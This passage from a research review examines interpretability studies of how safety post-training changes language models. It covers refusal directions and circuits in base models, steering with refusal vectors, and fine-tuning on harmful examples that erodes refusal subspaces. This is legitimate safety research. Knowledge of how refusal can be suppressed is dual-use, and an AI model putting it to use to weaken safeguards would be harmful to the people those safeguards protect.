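|---|---|---|---|
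| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.139 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.138 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.278 |

In two models, the groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did, as expected, because the test leaves out the neurons that DPO had pushed towards toxicity. Even so, the result supports the broader account, in which DPO leaves the toxic values in the weights and lowers toxicity through many small shifts. Yang and colleagues also matched DPO's toxicity score in Llama by editing activations without training, although the resulting text was slightly less similar to reference sentences.

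### Facts, truth, refusal and confidence

GPT-2 medium is small, and toxicity is only one of the things developers try to change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with versions that had received only SFT and with the developers' finished instruction-tuned models. Its main comparisons used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They looked for where the models store facts using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into the false one and recorded where this pushed the model towards answering "TRUE". In the Llama family, the maps for base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 or higher.

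This is weaker evidence about storage than it seems. As in the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, restoring an early activation at the subject may only supply the identity of the city, and any model that processes the sentence would show this effect at the same token. Du and colleagues also set values in the weaker half of each map's range to zero before comparing the maps, which makes them look more alike.

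Copying activations between models is more informative. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but copying them in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model could evidently still use the old representations, but it also produced new ones that the base model could not use.

Instruction tuning left the direction for truth almost unchanged. When Du and colleagues trained a truth probe on base Llama and applied it to the instruction-tuned version, its accuracy was at most 2.3 percentage points below that of a probe trained on the tuned model. Steering the tuned model along the base model's direction also worked about as well as steering it along its own.

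By contrast, the base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of its descendants. The table shows how often each Llama model refused harmless requests when Du and colleagues added a refusal direction to its activations. Without steering, each model refused at most 1 per cent of these requests.

| Model steered | Direction from base | Direction from SFT version | Direction from instruction-tuned version |
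|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | not tested | not tested |
| SFT version | 85% | 100% | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned version | 8% | 98% | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the old direction transfers poorly. The 8 per cent figure supports this, but the 85 per cent figure does not. The base direction worked well in the SFT version despite the low similarity, perhaps because later layers respond to only part of a vector, as in the Tokyo experiments. The SFT direction worked almost perfectly in the instruction-tuned model. This looks more like a gradual change than one mechanism replacing another.

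Post-trained models also differ from base models in how confident they are. Du and colleagues tested whether "entropy neurons", which make all of a model's predictions more or less certain without changing their ranking, cause this difference. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons do not explain the difference. The study examined only ten neurons in the last layer of each model, which leaves many other possible causes.

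### Refusal before alignment training

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 per cent for their chat versions. Both kinds of model refused about 3 per cent of harmless requests. Adding the chat version's refusal direction to the activations of the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B made them refuse more than 88 per cent of harmful requests. The mechanism that the chat direction acts on must therefore have existed before chat training.

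However, these base models may not have learned to refuse from ordinary human text. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 appeared after ChatGPT, so their training data may include refusals written by chatbots. LLaMA 1 7B is older and also refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and the refusal directions transferred less well between it and its chat version. A comment under the post reports a refusal rate of 13 per cent for Pythia 12B, another base model.

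Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for the parts of base models that produce these refusals. They trained a mask to select a small set of MLP neurons, which they call a refusal circuit. In Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the circuits contained less than 1 per cent of the neurons. With all other MLP neurons switched off, the models refused every harmful request in the test, compared with 16 to 48 per cent when intact. With only the circuit switched off, they refused almost none. Switching off a random set of the same size had a much smaller effect.

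The second result is good evidence that the base models rely on these neurons to refuse. The isolated circuit's perfect score is weaker evidence because it covers only harmful requests, on which a damaged network that refused everything would also score 100 per cent. The mask has about a million on/off settings in Llama-3-8B, so the isolated circuit may refuse by combining parts that do not normally work together.

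Repeated searches of the same model also found different circuits. Yu and colleagues measured their overlap by the Jaccard similarity,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of neurons that two circuits share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. The average was 0.26, so two circuits of equal size shared about 41 per cent of their neurons. That is far more than chance but too little to speak of a single refusal circuit.

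Yu and colleagues then followed the circuit through the early stages of safety training in Llama-3-8B, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The similarity between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and later circuits had a similarity of about 0.60 with the base model's. They interpret this as gradual drift. But since several circuits can do the same job, the search might have moved from one to another even if the model hadn't changed. Repeating the chain of searches on a single checkpoint would show how much of the drift comes from the method.

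### Training only the existing circuit

If alignment mainly strengthens a circuit that the base model already has, training that circuit alone should be enough. Yu and colleagues tested this with a LoRA update restricted to the circuit's neurons,

W' = W + MBA,

where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in one benchmark that still succeeded after SFT, averaged over four runs. (For Mistral, this test used the instruction-tuned version.)

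| Model | Before training | Circuit only | Random neurons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3 | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34.0 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Training the circuit clearly worked better than training a random set of neurons of the same size. But training random neurons also removed about 40 to 70 per cent of the successful requests, so refusal does not have to develop through the existing circuit. This fits Glass and colleagues' finding that a behaviour can return even when the edit is not reversed.

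Llama also refused fewer harmless requests after training only the circuit than after an ordinary LoRA update (1.6 against 18.8 per cent). But on the harmful requests in the same test set, training only the circuit reduced the success rate only from 64.5 to 62.0 per cent, while ordinary LoRA reduced it to 50.5 per cent. The main results do not show this drawback. Some of the improvement on harmless requests may therefore come from the model refusing less in general.

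### Different training, different refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which learns from preferred and rejected answers as DPO does. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions differed from one another. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning.

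The components that mattered most also differed. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after SFT, and it worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, an MLP in one of the last layers mattered most, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most whichever method Nguyen and colleagues used.

They attribute these differences to the training objective, but other causes are possible. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so they used a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it and the same 20,000 for the other two methods. They also used only one random seed. Wang and colleagues found that changing only the seed could produce a substantially different steering vector. The comparison therefore needs two runs of the same method with different seeds to show how much refusal directions differ by chance. In Gemma, the ranking of components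 after SFT and ORPO was unstable even when Nguyen and colleagues only resampled the test prompts.

The distinct result for training on reasoning is more convincing because it appeared in all three models. It may still be weak evidence about refusal itself, because a model trained this way starts its reply by discussing the request. Its activations just before the reply may therefore reflect the coming discussion more than a decision to refuse.

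### Reconnected or altered

These studies support two views of safety training. One is that it reconnects the model's existing features, changing when they activate and what they lead to. The other is that it changes the features themselves.

Small weight changes are weaker evidence for the first view than Lee and colleagues suggest. The change they measured left the weights with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the originals, yet it cut toxicity by more than half. Tests that move activations or directions between models are better evidence, because they show whether what one model computes still works in another. In such tests, post-training largely preserves the representation of truth, and a base model's activations for facts still work in the post-trained model.

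The evidence suggests that base models already have some of the machinery for refusal, which directions from chat models can activate. But training also changes the refusal direction, and the change appears to depend on the kind of training.

A direction can change even if the old features remain, because a difference of means merges every feature that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests into one vector. Suppose a model has two perpendicular refusal features, with strengths of 3 and 1 before training and 1 and 3 afterwards. Both features survive, but the combined directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. This is realistic because one model can contain several working refusal directions. In models trained with the method of *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), between four and six directions could each cause strong refusal when added alone. That method aims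 to create such redundancy, so ordinary models may have fewer.

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) argues that later fine-tuning can damage refusal features directly. Asif and Amiri represented refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a small subspace of the activations and tracked it while fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. Harmful requests activated the original subspace less and less, and the refusal subspace, remeasured at each stage, rotated away from the original. When they penalised changes inside the original subspace during training, the model learned new tasks and still refused harmful requests about as reliably as before.

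The two studies measured different things, so this result need not conflict with the intact edits of Glass and colleagues. Glass and colleagues examined weights, while Asif and Amiri measured activations, which can differ greatly even when the weights are nearly the same. One of the two fine-tuning methods that Asif and Amiri tested trained only small additions to the activations and left the original weights unchanged, yet the refusal subspace still shifted. Removing these additions restores the original refusals, so even a large shift in the activations can be suppression. Full fine-tuning leaves no separate part to remove, and we cannot tell from their measurements whether the old refusal features are still in the weights.
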